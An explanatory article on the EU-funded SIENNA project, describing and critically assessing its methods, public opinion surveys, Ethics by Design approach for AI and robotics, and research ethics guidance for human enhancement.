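# The SIENNA project: EU ethics frameworks for AI, robotics, human enhancement and genomics

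## What was SIENNA, and how did it reach its conclusions?

SIENNA was a European research project on the ethics, law and public acceptance of three fields of technology: human genomics, human enhancement, and artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. Human genomics covers the study of a person's complete DNA and the techniques for reading and changing it. Human enhancement means using technology to improve the body or mind beyond what is typical, rather than to restore health. The name SIENNA stands for "Stakeholder-informed ethics for new technologies with high socio-economic and human rights impact". A stakeholder here is anyone who is affected by a technology or can act on the project's findings about it.

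The project ran from 1 October 2017 to 31 March 2021. Its budget was €3,996,787.50, according to *Sustainability plan* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and colleagues, 2021). The money came from the "Science with and for Society" strand of Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020, under grant agreement 741716. The same strand also funded several sister projects on research ethics.

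Philip Brey, a professor of philosophy at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, coordinated a consortium of thirteen organisations, and the British company Trilateral Research was deputy coordinator. The other core partners were Uppsala University (Sweden), the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights (Poland), the European Network of Research Ethics Committees (Germany), the University of Granada (Spain), the Ionian University (Greece), Sciences Po (France), the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (Brazil), Dalian University of Technology (China) and the University of Cape Town (South Africa). Chuo University in Japan and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society were associate partners.

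The EU funded SIENNA partly to raise its own standing and partly to fill a gap in methods. According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of research results, SIENNA would "boost the EU's leadership in developing ethical standards". In their closing summary for the Commission, published on CORDIS as *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the researchers argued that society needed approaches for building ethical frameworks around new technologies and that hardly any existed.

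SIENNA studied these fields together because they overlap. Heidi Howard, who led the genomics work, pointed out in the launch statement, Uppsala University's *SIENNA*, that enhancement overlaps to some extent with both genomics and robotics. Editing a gene to give a child a chosen trait, for example, involves both genomics and enhancement. The fields also share difficult questions, such as where treatment stops and enhancement begins. Cosmetic surgery may be treatment for a burn victim but enhancement for someone with mild social distress. Howard presented studying the fields together as the new element and said the team would otherwise build on existing research in each. The project's breadth also had drawbacks, which are clearest in the opinion polling described below.

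### One sequence for three fields

The work plan gave each field the same 43 person-months and the same tasks. Researchers first reviewed what the technology could do, who used it, and its social and economic effects. They then used foresight methods to describe what it might become, and analysed the ethical issues that its present and future forms raise. Meanwhile, lawyers compared international, EU and national law, including human rights law, and other partners collected existing ethics codes. Kantar, a polling company under contract, gathered public opinion. The consortium used all of this to develop an ethical framework for each field. It was then to use the frameworks to produce practical tools, such as guidelines for research ethics committees (the bodies that review planned research and can require changes before it starts), codes of conduct for researchers and proposals for lawmakers.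 The last task was to produce a general version of the method for technologies that SIENNA had not studied.

The method for the ethical part dates from the project's first months. Rodrigues, Broadhead and colleagues (2018), in *The consortium's methodological handbook*, compared seven existing approaches and leaned on two of them: an impact assessment procedure from an earlier project, SATORI, and "anticipatory technology ethics", which Brey himself had proposed in 2012. They passed over value-sensitive design, a well-known way of building values into products, because it offers little help in foreseeing a product's effects. (The project returned to that family of methods when it wrote its guidance for AI developers.)

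The resulting analysis has six steps, which the handbook illustrates with the software that drives an autonomous car. First, the analyst sets the subject, aim and scope, which in this example limit the analysis to how the software's decisions affect road safety. Second, the analyst describes the software and its uses. Third, the analyst lists the people with a stake in it (drivers, other road users, designers, sellers) and the likely effects on them, for instance when the car brakes or swerves to avoid a collision. Fourth, the analyst identifies the ethical issue these effects raise, which is that the software has to rank the safety of its passengers against that of everyone else on the road. Fifth, the analyst weighs the competing values and may reach a verdict, perhaps that software that gives every person equal weight is preferable to software that favours the passenger. In an optional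 sixth step, the analyst turns the verdict into advice on design, liability or law.

SIENNA studied whole fields rather than single products, so its researchers worked at three levels. At the technology level, they looked for issues raised by a field as a whole, such as the risk that growing knowledge of the genome invites discrimination. At the artefact level, they looked for issues raised by types of product or procedure, such as the threat to privacy from social robots. At the application level, they considered who uses a product or procedure, where and for what purpose. A drug to sharpen concentration, for example, raises different issues when schoolchildren take it. The researchers expected to go back and forth between description, effects and issues until they were confident that they had found the aspects that mattered.

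The handbook required the first ethical analyses to lay out the arguments on the main conflicts of value without choosing between them. Moral judgments were to wait for the ethical frameworks. Rodrigues and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the analyses would still contain some implicit judgments.

### Judging technologies that do not exist yet

Anticipatory ethics uses foresight methods to analyse the ethics of a technology's likely future forms and uses before they exist. One example is moral enhancement, a procedure to improve a person's moral values. Nobody could offer such a procedure in 2018, but the handbook already contains a sample judgment that it would be wrong to perform it on people who cannot give informed consent. This is a favourable example for the method because the judgment requires so little prediction. Whether the procedure turns out to be a drug, an implant or a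 gene therapy, it will alter someone's values, and that person will either have agreed to it or not. A judgment about side effects or about who could afford the treatment would depend much more on guesses about the future.

The standard complaint against the approach is that it depends on guesswork. Brey (2017) himself called uncertainty the main problem for the ethics of emerging technology. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, went further. He argued that anticipatory approaches are too speculative because nobody can predict how a new technology will develop, and that society should instead treat the introduction of a technology as an experiment, subject to thirteen ethical conditions. Rodrigues and colleagues replied that this may suit projects that can avoid speculation, but that SIENNA's fields were too new to study without some.

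This reply is rather weak, because it shows that speculation was unavoidable given the project's questions, not that the results are reliable. The handbook concedes that academics currently have no way to validate foresight methods, and it cites a literature review which found that no single method rests on a robust foundation. Its proposed remedy was to combine several methods, including literature searches, citation analysis, expert interviews and questionnaires. Because the number of possible futures is unlimited, the researchers also preferred to look only for future developments that raise ethical issues. This keeps the work manageable but does not improve accuracy, and it could favour alarming developments over probable ones.

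The consortium kept the approach and generalised it at the end of the project. *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies* (Brey, King and colleagues, 2021) expanded the six steps to seven. Four prepare for the ethical analysis by settling the subject, aim and scope, clarifying the concepts and describing the technology. The other three are the analysis itself, which has descriptive and normative parts. Van de Poel was one of the report's three outside reviewers. A companion volume, *Methods for translating ethical analysis into instruments* (Brey, Dainow and colleagues, 2021), covers the stage after analysis. It sets out five general methods, including an eleven-step procedure for writing ethics guidelines, and includes the caveat that no procedure guarantees an ethical outcome.

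### Asking the public

The surveys and citizen panels cost about €1 million, a quarter of the budget. In March and April 2019, Kantar's interviewers telephoned random landline and mobile numbers in seven EU countries (France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden) and four others (Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United States). They interviewed about 1,000 adults in each country, 11,088 in all. The researchers ruled out an online survey because it would have missed people without internet access. They had planned to poll in China, where one partner was based, but replaced it with South Korea because a new Chinese law required government consent for social surveys.

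The results are in three reports: *Public views on artificial intelligence and robots* (Hamlyn, Brey and colleagues, 2019); *Public views of human enhancement technologies in 11 EU and non-EU countries* (Prudhomme, Nagel and colleagues, 2019); and *Public views on genetics, genomics and gene editing* (Hanson, Howard and colleagues, 2019). Their averages weight every country equally, regardless of population. They also obscure a lot of detail, as the answers to a few of the questions show.

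| Share of respondents who thought that... | Average | High | Low | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots at work and in public may look and behave like humans | 29% | South Korea 52% | France 17% | Hamlyn and colleagues |
| machines will be able to replace professionals such as doctors within 20 years | 45% | South Korea 72% | Germany 31% | Hamlyn and colleagues |
| parents should be allowed to enhance features of a healthy baby | 36% | South Africa 72% | Sweden 15% | Prudhomme and colleagues |
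| employers in certain professions may require enhancement of new staff | 48% | South Africa 78% | Netherlands 27% | Prudhomme and colleagues |
| all babies should have all their DNA analysed at birth | 43% | South Africa 75% | Germany 22% | Hanson and colleagues |

(On the replacement of professionals, the executive summary of the AI report swaps the figures for "likely" and "unlikely". The detailed results have 45% likely and 53% unlikely.)

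The more pessimistic answers about AI and robots were responses to extreme scenarios. Interviewers asked people to suppose that machines "were able to perform most of the jobs currently done by humans", and some 61% expected this to increase inequality between rich and poor. Interviewers also asked them to imagine intelligent machines everywhere, from schools to restaurants, and 55% expected people to lose control over their own decisions. When asked simply how positive they felt about the technology's impact on their country, respondents were mildly hopeful overall, with 46% giving a score above the midpoint and 30% one below it.

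For enhancement, each respondent heard about two of four imagined technologies, so each figure comes from half the sample. Support was 56% for improving people's moral values, 55% for making people more intelligent, 52% for letting a person choose an emotion and 47% for living to 120. Support for each of the four ranged from 67% to 78% in Brazil and from 23% to 43% in Germany.

The genomics survey suggests that people judge the means as well as the end. In it, 65% found laboratory experiments on human embryos acceptable for learning how to treat or cure severe health conditions, but the same share found them unacceptable for learning how to increase intelligence. Yet a majority in the enhancement part of the survey supported technology that makes people more intelligent.

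Between 2% and 8% of the eligible phone numbers led to a completed interview, a rate that Hamlyn and colleagues describe as normal for such surveys. Respondents were unusually well educated. In South Korea, 76% of the sample had a degree, compared with 36% of the population. Kantar weighted the answers to correct for age, gender, education and employment, which widened the margin of error for South Korea to as much as 5.9 percentage points. Weighting on those traits cannot fully correct for a greater interest in technology among respondents.

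Time was also limited, because the project had chosen to study three fields and a single call had to cover them all. The median respondent spent 4.2 minutes on AI and robotics, 5.5 on enhancement and 6.3 on genomics. Kantar had tested the questions on ten people in each of three countries and simplified those that proved too complex. Respondents had to answer on the spot, and interviewers did not read out "don't know" as an option.

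The citizen panels were meant to explore people's views in more depth. Kantar held them in April 2019, in Paris and Hamburg on the 6th, Warsaw and Athens on the 13th, and Madrid on the 27th. Each panel had 50 to 53 participants, for a total of 253. At least ten on each panel came from groups that the technologies might put at a disadvantage, such as people with disabilities or genetic conditions, immigrants and those over 70. Participants spent two hours on each field, mostly in groups of ten or eleven, and consortium members were available to answer questions.

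According to SIENNA's *Qualitative research exploring public attitudes to human genomics* (2019), participants were more comfortable with genetic technologies that were voluntary, affected only the person concerned and addressed a serious illness. They worried about compulsory screening, "designer babies", theft of genetic data and harm to descendants who had not consented.

In SIENNA's *Qualitative research exploring public attitudes to human enhancement technologies*, Kantar reported that participants in the enhancement sessions did not grasp that enhancement means improving healthy people beyond the normal, and kept confusing it with medical treatment. They had two hours and experts in the room, so many telephone survey respondents, who had five minutes, probably missed the distinction too. Some of the support for enhancement in the survey may therefore be support for medical treatment.

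### Did public opinion shape the guidelines?

The project never intended to let majorities decide. Rodrigues and colleagues wrote that it had to avoid both ignoring what stakeholders think and letting their preferences dictate moral conclusions. Stakeholders could point out issues that the ethicists had overlooked, propose solutions and comment on drafts. According to the handbook, their role stopped there because they often lack the expertise to reach considered judgments across a broad range of issues. This argument may suit the ethicists, but the survey results give it some support, since national majorities pointed in opposite directions and a guideline for the whole EU could not simply follow them.

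According to the survey reports, the ethical frameworks and codes of conduct would "consult" the results. This promise does not inspire much confidence, because all three reports identify the framework as Task 2.7, the genomics framework, even in the volumes on AI and enhancement. Someone seems to have copied the entry between reports. The closing summary on CORDIS lists public consultation among the inputs to the frameworks but does not connect any finding to any rule.

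The people responsible for the research repeatedly lowered expectations for it. Uppsala University, which had written the genomics questions, declined in a footnote to take responsibility for the report by Hanson and colleagues. Kantar warned against using the panels' suggestions to inform decisions about regulation. In a foreword added to the survey reports in September 2020, a year after publication, Brey cautioned against over-interpreting the results, which he said could refine or add to policy questions but not answer them. The research therefore probably had much more influence on which concerns the guidelines covered than on their conclusions. Respondents may have accepted that limited role, since 25% said scientists should be most responsible for decisions about the use of genetic technologies, while 12% said the public should.

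## How does SIENNA's method build ethics into AI systems?

SIENNA defined AI and robots broadly. *An Ethical framework for the development and use of AI and robotics* (Brey, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) defines AI as the science and engineering of machines whose capabilities count as intelligent by human standards. It defines a robot as an electro-mechanical machine with sensors and actuators (parts that produce movement) that can move all or part of itself and carry out tasks at least partly on its own. A factory arm bolted to the floor can therefore be a robot, but a chatbot is only AI.

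Some ethical issues arise with almost any AI system. Data about people tends to reflect the biases of the society it comes from, and a system trained on that data may repeat those biases. Many systems reach decisions that nobody can fully explain, so the people affected have trouble contesting those decisions. A system can also unintentionally restrict people's choices because its developers did not imagine that others might want to live differently.

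Other issues depend on the application. A chatbot can pass for a human, a robot can injure someone, and systems used in media or politics can spread false information. Resseguier, Brey and colleagues (2021) write in *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* that governments must decide whether to legislate on morally controversial technologies, including automated tracking and profiling, behaviour and emotion recognition, and automated lethal weapons.

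SIENNA had planned to write a code of conduct for this field, but other organisations published ethical principles for AI first. In 2019 alone, these came from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), the engineering association IEEE, China's science ministry and the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. Brey and colleagues found that the OECD, IEEE and expert group texts agreed on nine principles, such as privacy, fairness and transparency, and that the Chinese text largely matched them. Stakeholders told the project they wanted practical instructions rather than another list of principles. SIENNA therefore adopted the expert group's principles, with small changes, and concentrated on how to apply them.

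### From principles to tasks

The main result was Ethics by Design, a method for turning ethical principles into tasks at each stage of building an AI system. SIENNA developed it from earlier work by a sister project, SHERPA, and finished its own version in February 2021. That November, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) adapted the method for researchers applying for EU funding.

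The method assumes that design choices have ethical consequences of their own. If an app automatically collects and passes on its users' personal information without their consent, it violates their privacy almost regardless of how they use it. The method also assumes that most engineers have no training in ethical analysis. It therefore gives them ready-made tasks so that they don't have to work out the ethics themselves, but they decide how to carry out each task.

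Dainow and Brey use six principles:

- Human agency covers autonomy, dignity and freedom. A system must not coerce, deceive or manipulate people, and developers must not deliberately make it addictive. It must not decide fundamental personal, economic or political matters without human oversight and a way for people to seek redress.
- Privacy and data governance means processing personal data lawfully, using no more than necessary and protecting them from leaks. Humans should also be able to audit how a project acquired, stored and used its data.
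- Fairness rules out discrimination, for instance by race, gender or disability, but does not require equal outcomes. Developers must say how they will make sure that their data represent the people concerned.
- Well-being applies to individuals, society and the environment. It includes safety at work, the quality of public debate and the environmental effects of the supply chain.
- Transparency means that people know when they are dealing with an AI, what it is for and what its limits are. Where relevant, they should also be able to find out why it made a decision.
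- Accountability and oversight means that humans can supervise and override the system, and that someone answers for what it does. Developers who want to leave out human oversight must give compelling reasons.

(The drafting was apparently hurried. The published section on privacy still contains two comments from someone reviewing the text, one of them asking whether to add requirements on data trusts.)

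SIENNA's method lacks one of the expert group's seven headings, technical robustness and safety, which concerns whether a system works reliably and withstands errors and attacks. Parts of it come up under privacy and well-being, but the guidance covers bias and documentation in much more depth than reliability. This is probably because SIENNA regarded reliability as something engineers already look after, and wanted them to take ethics equally seriously.

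The method has five layers, which lead from the abstract to the specific. The top layer consists of principles, such as fairness. The second turns each principle into requirements for the system, which for fairness include showing no racial bias. The third gives developers guidelines for meeting those requirements. For example, they should screen their data for discriminatory bias and correct any they find. In the fourth, developers fit the guidelines into the methodology they already use, such as Agile, in which teams build software in short, repeated cycles. The fifth consists of tools, for instance Datasheets for Datasets, a template for documenting a dataset. If anyone challenges them, developers must be able to show how they looked for bias and why they chose that technique.

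### Six phases and 63 tasks

Dainow and Brey divide the development of an AI system into six phases and assign tasks to each.

| Phase | Number of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | 2 | Ask outside stakeholders which ethical issues they foresee |
| Specification of requirements | 5 | Assess the ethical risks of the complete design plan |
| High-level design | 21 | Include a spoken emergency stop if a potentially harmful system takes voice commands |
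| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Test imported data for bias instead of assuming there is none |
| Detailed design and development | 21 | Protect personal data that the system infers as well as data collected earlier |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Formally try to predict the consequences of the system's operation |

Teams do not have to go through the phases in order, and an Agile team will repeat some of them. Two thirds of the tasks are in the two design phases, because the aim is to prevent problems rather than fix them later. A system that does its job but fails an ethical requirement is unfinished, and the team should treat the failure as seriously as a bug.

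The tasks vary greatly in size, from documenting the code properly to designing mechanisms for human oversight and external audit after deployment. Many apply only "whenever possible" or "if relevant". These qualifiers make the list usable for very different projects, but also make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a team has complied.

Dainow and Brey write that a project should not proceed past the first phase if the system's aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles. They are most concerned about systems that limit human rights, subordinate, deceive or manipulate people, violate their bodily or mental integrity, create attachment or addiction, or take away human control over major personal, moral or political decisions. They also reject objectives likely to cause physical, psychological or financial harm, or to damage the environment or social institutions. SIENNA's own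 version gives the example of a system that collects people's biometric data (such as face scans) without consent and uses AI to hide the collection.

For lesser problems, such as a system that could lead to unfair discrimination, developers should modify the system's objectives and reduce the risk. If a violation is hypothetical or highly unlikely, they may keep the objectives but must take precautions. The boundary is not sharp, since Dainow and Brey treat loan approval as something developers may automate with the right safeguards, even though a system that refuses people loans may well harm some of them financially.

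The rule that users must know they are dealing with an AI comes up in nearly every phase:

1. While setting objectives, the team answers a checklist question about whether users will be aware of it. In SIENNA's own version, a system that hides the fact is a case of serious non-compliance.
2. While specifying requirements, the team checks its plans against the rule. It then adds to the specification that the system must have some way of informing users, and that its interface and output should not pass for human.
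3. In high-level design, the team checks each planned feature for its potential to mislead people and designs the notice. Labelling the system a "chatbot" may not be enough, because some people do not know what the word means.
4. The data phase has no task on this point.
5. In detailed development, programmers build the notice.
6. In testing, the team checks whether users have actually understood that they are dealing with a machine, at least where a misunderstanding would deceive or harm them. If people overlook the notice, the system fails, even if the notice works exactly as designed.

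How much a team has to do also depends on the stakes. Dainow and Brey compare a system that approves personal loans with one that manages appointments. The loan system must be able to explain every decision in a form people can read, because its decisions affect individuals. The appointment system may have only a limited effect on anyone's life, so it needs less transparency. If a team believes it cannot technically meet a requirement, approval will depend partly on how important that requirement is.

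SIENNA's own version compared loans with a city's traffic lights. The newer example is less clear-cut, because an appointment system could do serious harm if it decides which patients see a doctor first. Developers therefore have to judge the stakes by the software's particular use rather than its type.

### Ethics of use and the wider strategy

Developers cannot control everything that happens to a system after they hand it over, so Dainow and Brey added guidance on "ethics of use" for organisations that acquire, deploy and monitor AI. An organisation is responsible for the ethical state of any system it uses, even if someone else built it. When it orders a custom-built system, it should prefer a developer who follows Ethics by Design, and it can start by asking for samples of the documentation. It must then keep monitoring the system, since some problems appear only in real use. It also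 needs a channel for complaints, bearing in mind that AI systems often cause problems for people nobody expected them to affect.

One of the six documents in SIENNA's strategy for AI covers both Ethics by Design and ethics of use. An umbrella document, written mainly by Brey, identifies seven groups of stakeholders, from developers to the general public, and seven kinds of measures they can take.

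The document on industry, written mainly by Dainow, starts from the view that companies will adopt ethical AI only if it is profitable. Legislation alone would not be enough, because companies could move their development abroad or drop products that regulation had made unprofitable. Dainow proposed certificates for AI products, for their installation, for the platforms that other products run on, and for staff and training courses. A label like the EU's energy labels would show buyers a product's ethical status. To create demand for certified products, insurers would offer better rates for them, and public bodies, whose purchases make up 14% of the EU's GDP, would accept only certified products in tenders. Governments could announce this rule three to five years in advance.

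This label seems to conflict with the umbrella document, which states that no product is ethical in itself and that the strategy does not aim to label products "ethical". The comparison with energy labels is also weak, because laboratories can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, whereas most of SIENNA's requirements call for judgment.

The more conventional proposals on education would make ethics part of computer science and engineering degrees, following the example of a Harvard module. They also cover law and business students, staff training and public awareness. Another document contains 27 research ethics guidelines, grouped under the same six principles. Universities, companies and funders can use them on their own or add them to broader rules for computer science or for research in general. Ethics by Design continues throughout development, unlike a research ethics committee's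 review.

### Is the method too rigid or too heavy?

Some critics object that the method fixes its values in advance. Its designers reply that they chose its six values because international bodies broadly agree on them and because many reflect long-established human rights. Developers may add or remove values, but the designers have worked out tasks only for the original six.

The reply is reasonable, but agreement on the word "fairness" does not settle what is fair. Resseguier and colleagues distinguish three meanings: treating everyone the same, giving people what they deserve and following the relevant rules. Principles can also conflict. To check for bias, developers may need data on people's race or health, while data minimisation requires them to process as little personal data as possible. Dainow and Brey write that developers must neither use data minimisation to hide bias nor harm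 privacy, but they do not explain how to choose when checking for bias conflicts with protecting privacy. The method's designers largely leave each organisation to decide what a value means for its own system.

Another complaint is that a list of tasks leaves too little room for reflection. The designers answer by separating routine issues from special ones. Routine issues, such as algorithmic bias, come up in most projects and need little fresh thought. An early ethical impact assessment, preferably by an ethicist working with the developers, is meant to uncover the special ones. However, this defence relies on an assessment that teams can skip. SIENNA's own version says they "should" perform it, while Dainow and Brey only recommend it, and recommend an ethicist only "if available".

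Developers may also find the method too cumbersome, because they have to read about 30 pages, fit the six phases to their own way of working and carry out dozens of tasks. The designers respond that nobody can deal seriously with ethics in a few hours and that a team has to learn the method only once. They add that a project can take several person-years, so even half a percent of that time could amount to weeks or months. But half a percent of five person-years is little more than one working week. If the method takes weeks or months, it will use a much larger share of a typical project.

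In an appendix for managers, SIENNA warns that Ethics by Design will not speed up development, make it easier or reduce costs. Development will almost certainly slow down while an organisation learns the method, and is unlikely to return to its former speed. SIENNA also tells managers to expect resistance from staff who resent explaining their decisions to outsiders. Dainow and Brey left this appendix out of the version for EU applicants, which mentions only that existing tools and structures might need modification.

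Anaïs Resseguier and Rowena Rodrigues of Trilateral Research, who were both part of the project, made a more fundamental criticism. They argued that AI ethics relies too heavily on principles, which they considered useful but too abstract to deal well with deep social and political problems or with the practical effects of AI. They called for "ethics as attention to context", which would look at the particular situation and the relations between the people in it. SIENNA included this argument in its AI strategy to complement the principles, not replace them.

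Developers who complete all the tasks on bias may produce a face recognition system that is equally accurate for everyone, but whether the police should use it at a demonstration is a separate question. Ethics by Design leaves room for such questions, mainly when the team sets its objectives and consults stakeholders. But that phase has only two of the 63 tasks, and the people who answer the questions are usually the ones who want to build the system.

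### Does it produce better systems?

There was little experience of using the method when SIENNA ended. In October 2021, seven months later, Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that there were still few use cases. They had begun training people in the method on a small scale. Two courses that month drew 39 and 31 participants, roughly half of those who had registered.

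The method has since had some use outside the two projects. *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024), from the European AI ethics initiative AI4People, uses a definition in line with Dainow and Brey's. This shows that others know the method and find it a useful starting point, but not that it works. A proper test would compare systems built with the method to similar systems built without it, for example by counting how many users mistake each chatbot for a person. The designers have defended Ethics by Design with arguments but have not offered such a comparison, so its effect on finished systems remains unmeasured.

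## What did SIENNA propose for human enhancement and genomics?

SIENNA had very few existing principles to borrow for human enhancement, whereas for AI it could use those that other organisations had already agreed on. Tambornino and Lanzerath (2019), in *Survey of REC approaches and codes for human enhancement* (REC stands for "research ethics committee"), reported that searches in twelve countries had found no general ethics code for the field. The codes they found covered parts of it, most often the non-medical use of drugs. None of the twelve countries had a professional organisation for enhancement, and Brazilian Portuguese had no equivalent term.

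One likely reason is that hardly anyone works openly on enhancement. Josepine Fernow, who led SIENNA's communications, wrote on The Ethics Blog that enhancement had been by far the most challenging of the three fields. She added that very few of the people who develop medicines, prosthetics or implants would describe their work as enhancement.

In *Proposal for an ethical framework for human enhancement*, Kühler, Wagner and Brey (2020) first asked whether guidelines were premature. Regulators are used to assessing treatments, so a company with a product for healthy people has trouble getting permission even to test it. They still favoured guidelines, because they expected enhancement to arrive through therapy. Once a company has paid for trials of a treatment, offering something very similar to healthy people takes little extra money or testing. Defence departments in several countries also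 had enhancement programmes.

### What counts as enhancement?

Kühler and colleagues' formal definition of human enhancement covers only changes in or on the body. *Ethical guidance for research with a potential for human enhancement* (Erden and Brey, 2021) adds that the improvement must go beyond "normal" functioning. Without that condition, the definition would also cover a hip replacement.

Erden and Brey use the term "therapeutic enhancement" for treatments that also enhance the patient, such as an artificial leg that outperforms a natural one. Non-therapeutic enhancement is for people who were already healthy. The guidance does not cover coffee or night-vision goggles, which do not change the body or mind beyond typical levels.

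Erden and Brey divide enhancements into six types, some of which hardly existed when they wrote.

| Type | What it improves | Example | State in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Strength, endurance or range of abilities | Being able to see clearly in the dark | Limited |
| Cognitive | Intelligence, focus or creativity | A drug that helps healthy people concentrate | Limited |
| Emotional | Control over moods and emotions | A pill that quickly makes someone happy | Largely science fiction |
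| Cosmetic | Appearance | Plastic surgery, magnetic fingertips | Large market |
| Moral | Attitudes and behaviour | Reducing implicit bias | Largely science fiction |
| Longevity | Lifespan, or health in old age | Slowing the ageing of the body | Largely science fiction |

### How the guidance works

Erden and Brey wrote the guidance for the ethics review of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. The guidance starts with two screening questions. Does the research aim, even partly, to enhance people beyond typical levels? If not, could someone use its results for that purpose without significant further research? A team that answers yes to either question should follow the rest of the procedure.

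Suppose a team is developing an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, for people who have difficulty walking. With small adaptations, healthy warehouse workers could wear it to lift heavier loads. (Erden and Brey use a very similar device as an example.) The team does not intend to enhance anyone, so it answers no to the first question, but it has to answer yes to the second. If the team named warehouse workers as intended users, it would also answer yes to the first question.

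Kühler and colleagues had proposed a third question, about whether the research was likely to lead to further innovations that could enhance people. The 2021 guidance leaves it out, which keeps the procedure manageable because a great deal of basic research in genetics or neuroscience might eventually contribute to enhancement. But it also means some projects go unnoticed when they are easiest to change.

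The procedure then has four steps:

1. In its funding proposal, the team declares enhancement as an ethical issue, makes a preliminary assessment and says which parts of the project will deal with it. It also checks for anything that would rule the project out.
2. When the project begins, the team makes a fuller assessment and plans how to avoid or reduce the problems. A trained ethicist should be able to do this together with the researchers, but the whole consortium is responsible for carrying out the plan.
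3. During the project, the team updates the assessment and checks whether its measures are working.
4. The team documents the assessment, the plan and how it carried them out.

Erden and Brey provide guidelines under five headings for the fuller assessment. They do not apply these guidelines to the exoskeleton, but most of the answers are fairly clear.

The first heading is basic moral and legal permissibility. A project cannot go ahead or receive funding if it involves genetic enhancement or destroys healthy tissue without medical necessity, unless the team can redesign it. Experiments that expose people to significant risks without a clear medical benefit are also likely to be unethical. The exoskeleton stays outside the body, so it should pass as long as any tests on healthy people carry little risk.

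The guidelines on autonomy mostly concern effects on the mind, which are not a serious problem for a mechanical frame. An enhancement must not impair independent thought, suppress empathy to make better soldiers, or change someone's personality in a way that limits their control over their identity.

Health, safety and well-being are more difficult because the two groups of users would benefit differently. Being able to walk may justify a risk of falling that being able to lift heavier boxes does not, so the team should assess the groups separately. It can test the device on disabled users in a clinical trial. Clinical trials are only for therapeutic uses, so for healthy workers the team would need an equivalent study of safety and effectiveness.

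Under fairness and equality, Erden and Brey list strength among the abilities that matter most for success in life. The team should consider how people could get equal access to the device and whether employers might discriminate against workers who do not wear it. The team should also avoid reinforcing stereotypes about disabled bodies.

The last heading, informed consent and privacy, matters most for the warehouse. An exoskeleton could record where workers go and how they use it, and workers may be unable to refuse to wear one. Erden and Brey call for "extreme caution" with enhancements for workplaces, schools and armed forces, and advise against developing internal or irreversible ones for these settings. An exoskeleton is neither, so the team may continue, but it has to assess and reduce the risk of coercion. It could, for example, design the device not to report on individual workers.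 However, the team cannot stop an employer from later setting targets that only workers with an exoskeleton can meet, because the guidance applies to research projects and not to the companies that buy the results.

### Can the guidelines satisfy both advocates and critics?

Advocates of enhancement, sometimes called transhumanists, emphasise individual choice and the benefits of overcoming human limits. Enhancement might help people resist disease or adapt to new environments. Critics, sometimes called bioconservatives, point to risks to health and equality, and some argue that people should not take control of human evolution.

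Some of the criticism does not depend on any view of human nature. Kühler and colleagues point out that students who take ADHD medicines to study may raise the standard for passing a test, which puts pressure on everyone else to take them too. Expensive enhancements could also widen the gap between rich and poor. If a mood-altering drug changes someone's personality, the person before and the person after may disagree about whether taking it was right, and it is unclear whose consent should count.

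SIENNA's earlier ethical analysis of enhancement had identified such issues without trying to resolve them. Kühler and colleagues then offered research ethics committees three options: ban enhancement research, allow it under certain conditions, or only ask researchers to reflect on it. Committees would choose according to local values. This accommodates almost everyone, but only because it leaves the main question open, so a committee in one country could approve a project that a committee in another would reject.

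The 2021 guidance is more definite. It does not ban enhancement in general, but it requires researchers to show that the benefits justify the risks. This gives both advocates and critics some of what they want, though in practice the critics get more. Erden and Brey acknowledge that a new enhancement inside the body would need safety studies before anyone could use it, and that these studies may be hard to get approved because they offer no proven medical benefit. The easiest way to develop such an enhancement is therefore still to develop a treatment first, so the second screening question is the more important one.

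The guidance does much less to address the objection that enhancement is wrong in itself. It would probably allow a non-genetic enhancement that was safe, voluntary and available to everyone. SIENNA's policy brief *Promoting ethics for human enhancement technologies* (2021) reports that stakeholders could agree on some core topics. These mostly concern what to consider and when, such as the value of thinking about ethics early, and do not include whether any particular enhancement is acceptable.

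### Is there a "normal" to go beyond?

Kühler and colleagues admit that the line between therapy and enhancement remains contested. An antidepressant is a treatment for someone with depression but may be a mood enhancer for someone without it. The University of Twente used a similar example in November 2022, when it announced the publication of Erden and Brey's *Ethics guidelines for human enhancement R&D* (2022) in the journal *Science*. Amphetamine helps people with ADHD control some symptoms, which may outweigh side effects such as anxiety, but healthy people who take it to stay alert run risks without treating any condition.

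Such cases are manageable if doctors can tell who is ill. Other cases are harder because the guidance uses "typical", "average" and "normal" almost interchangeably. Weak muscles are typical at 85, so a drug that gave an 85-year-old the strength of an average adult would be an enhancement compared with other 85-year-olds, but not compared with the whole population.

The guidance is also inconsistent about prevention. Erden and Brey list vaccines under longevity enhancement, yet count preventing disease as part of medicine. They give genetic modification against disease as an example of enhancement, and later say that genetic enhancement is illegal under the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and biomedicine. But the article they quote allows changes to the genome for preventive purposes, provided the aim is not to alter the genomes of descendants. Editing an adult's genes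 to prevent an infection could therefore be lawful, even though it fits their description of enhancement.

This vagueness does little harm for many projects. The screening questions cover treatments that could also enhance people, so the team working on the exoskeleton does not have to decide exactly where therapy stops. The guidance also emphasizes features that are easier to identify, such as whether an intervention is internal or irreversible. But the line between therapy and enhancement still affects whether researchers can run a clinical trial and whether they may alter someone's genes, so the definition is least reliable for some of the riskiest projects.

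A related objection is that eyebrow lifts, memory drugs and inherited genetic changes have too little in common for one set of guidelines. Kühler and colleagues reply that therapies are also very different, yet general rules such as the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on humans, cover them. The comparison is limited, because therapies share the aim of helping someone who is ill and there is no equally compelling aim behind all enhancements. Kühler and colleagues concede that general guidelines might be too vague, and recommend adding specific ones for particular fields or types of enhancement where necessary.

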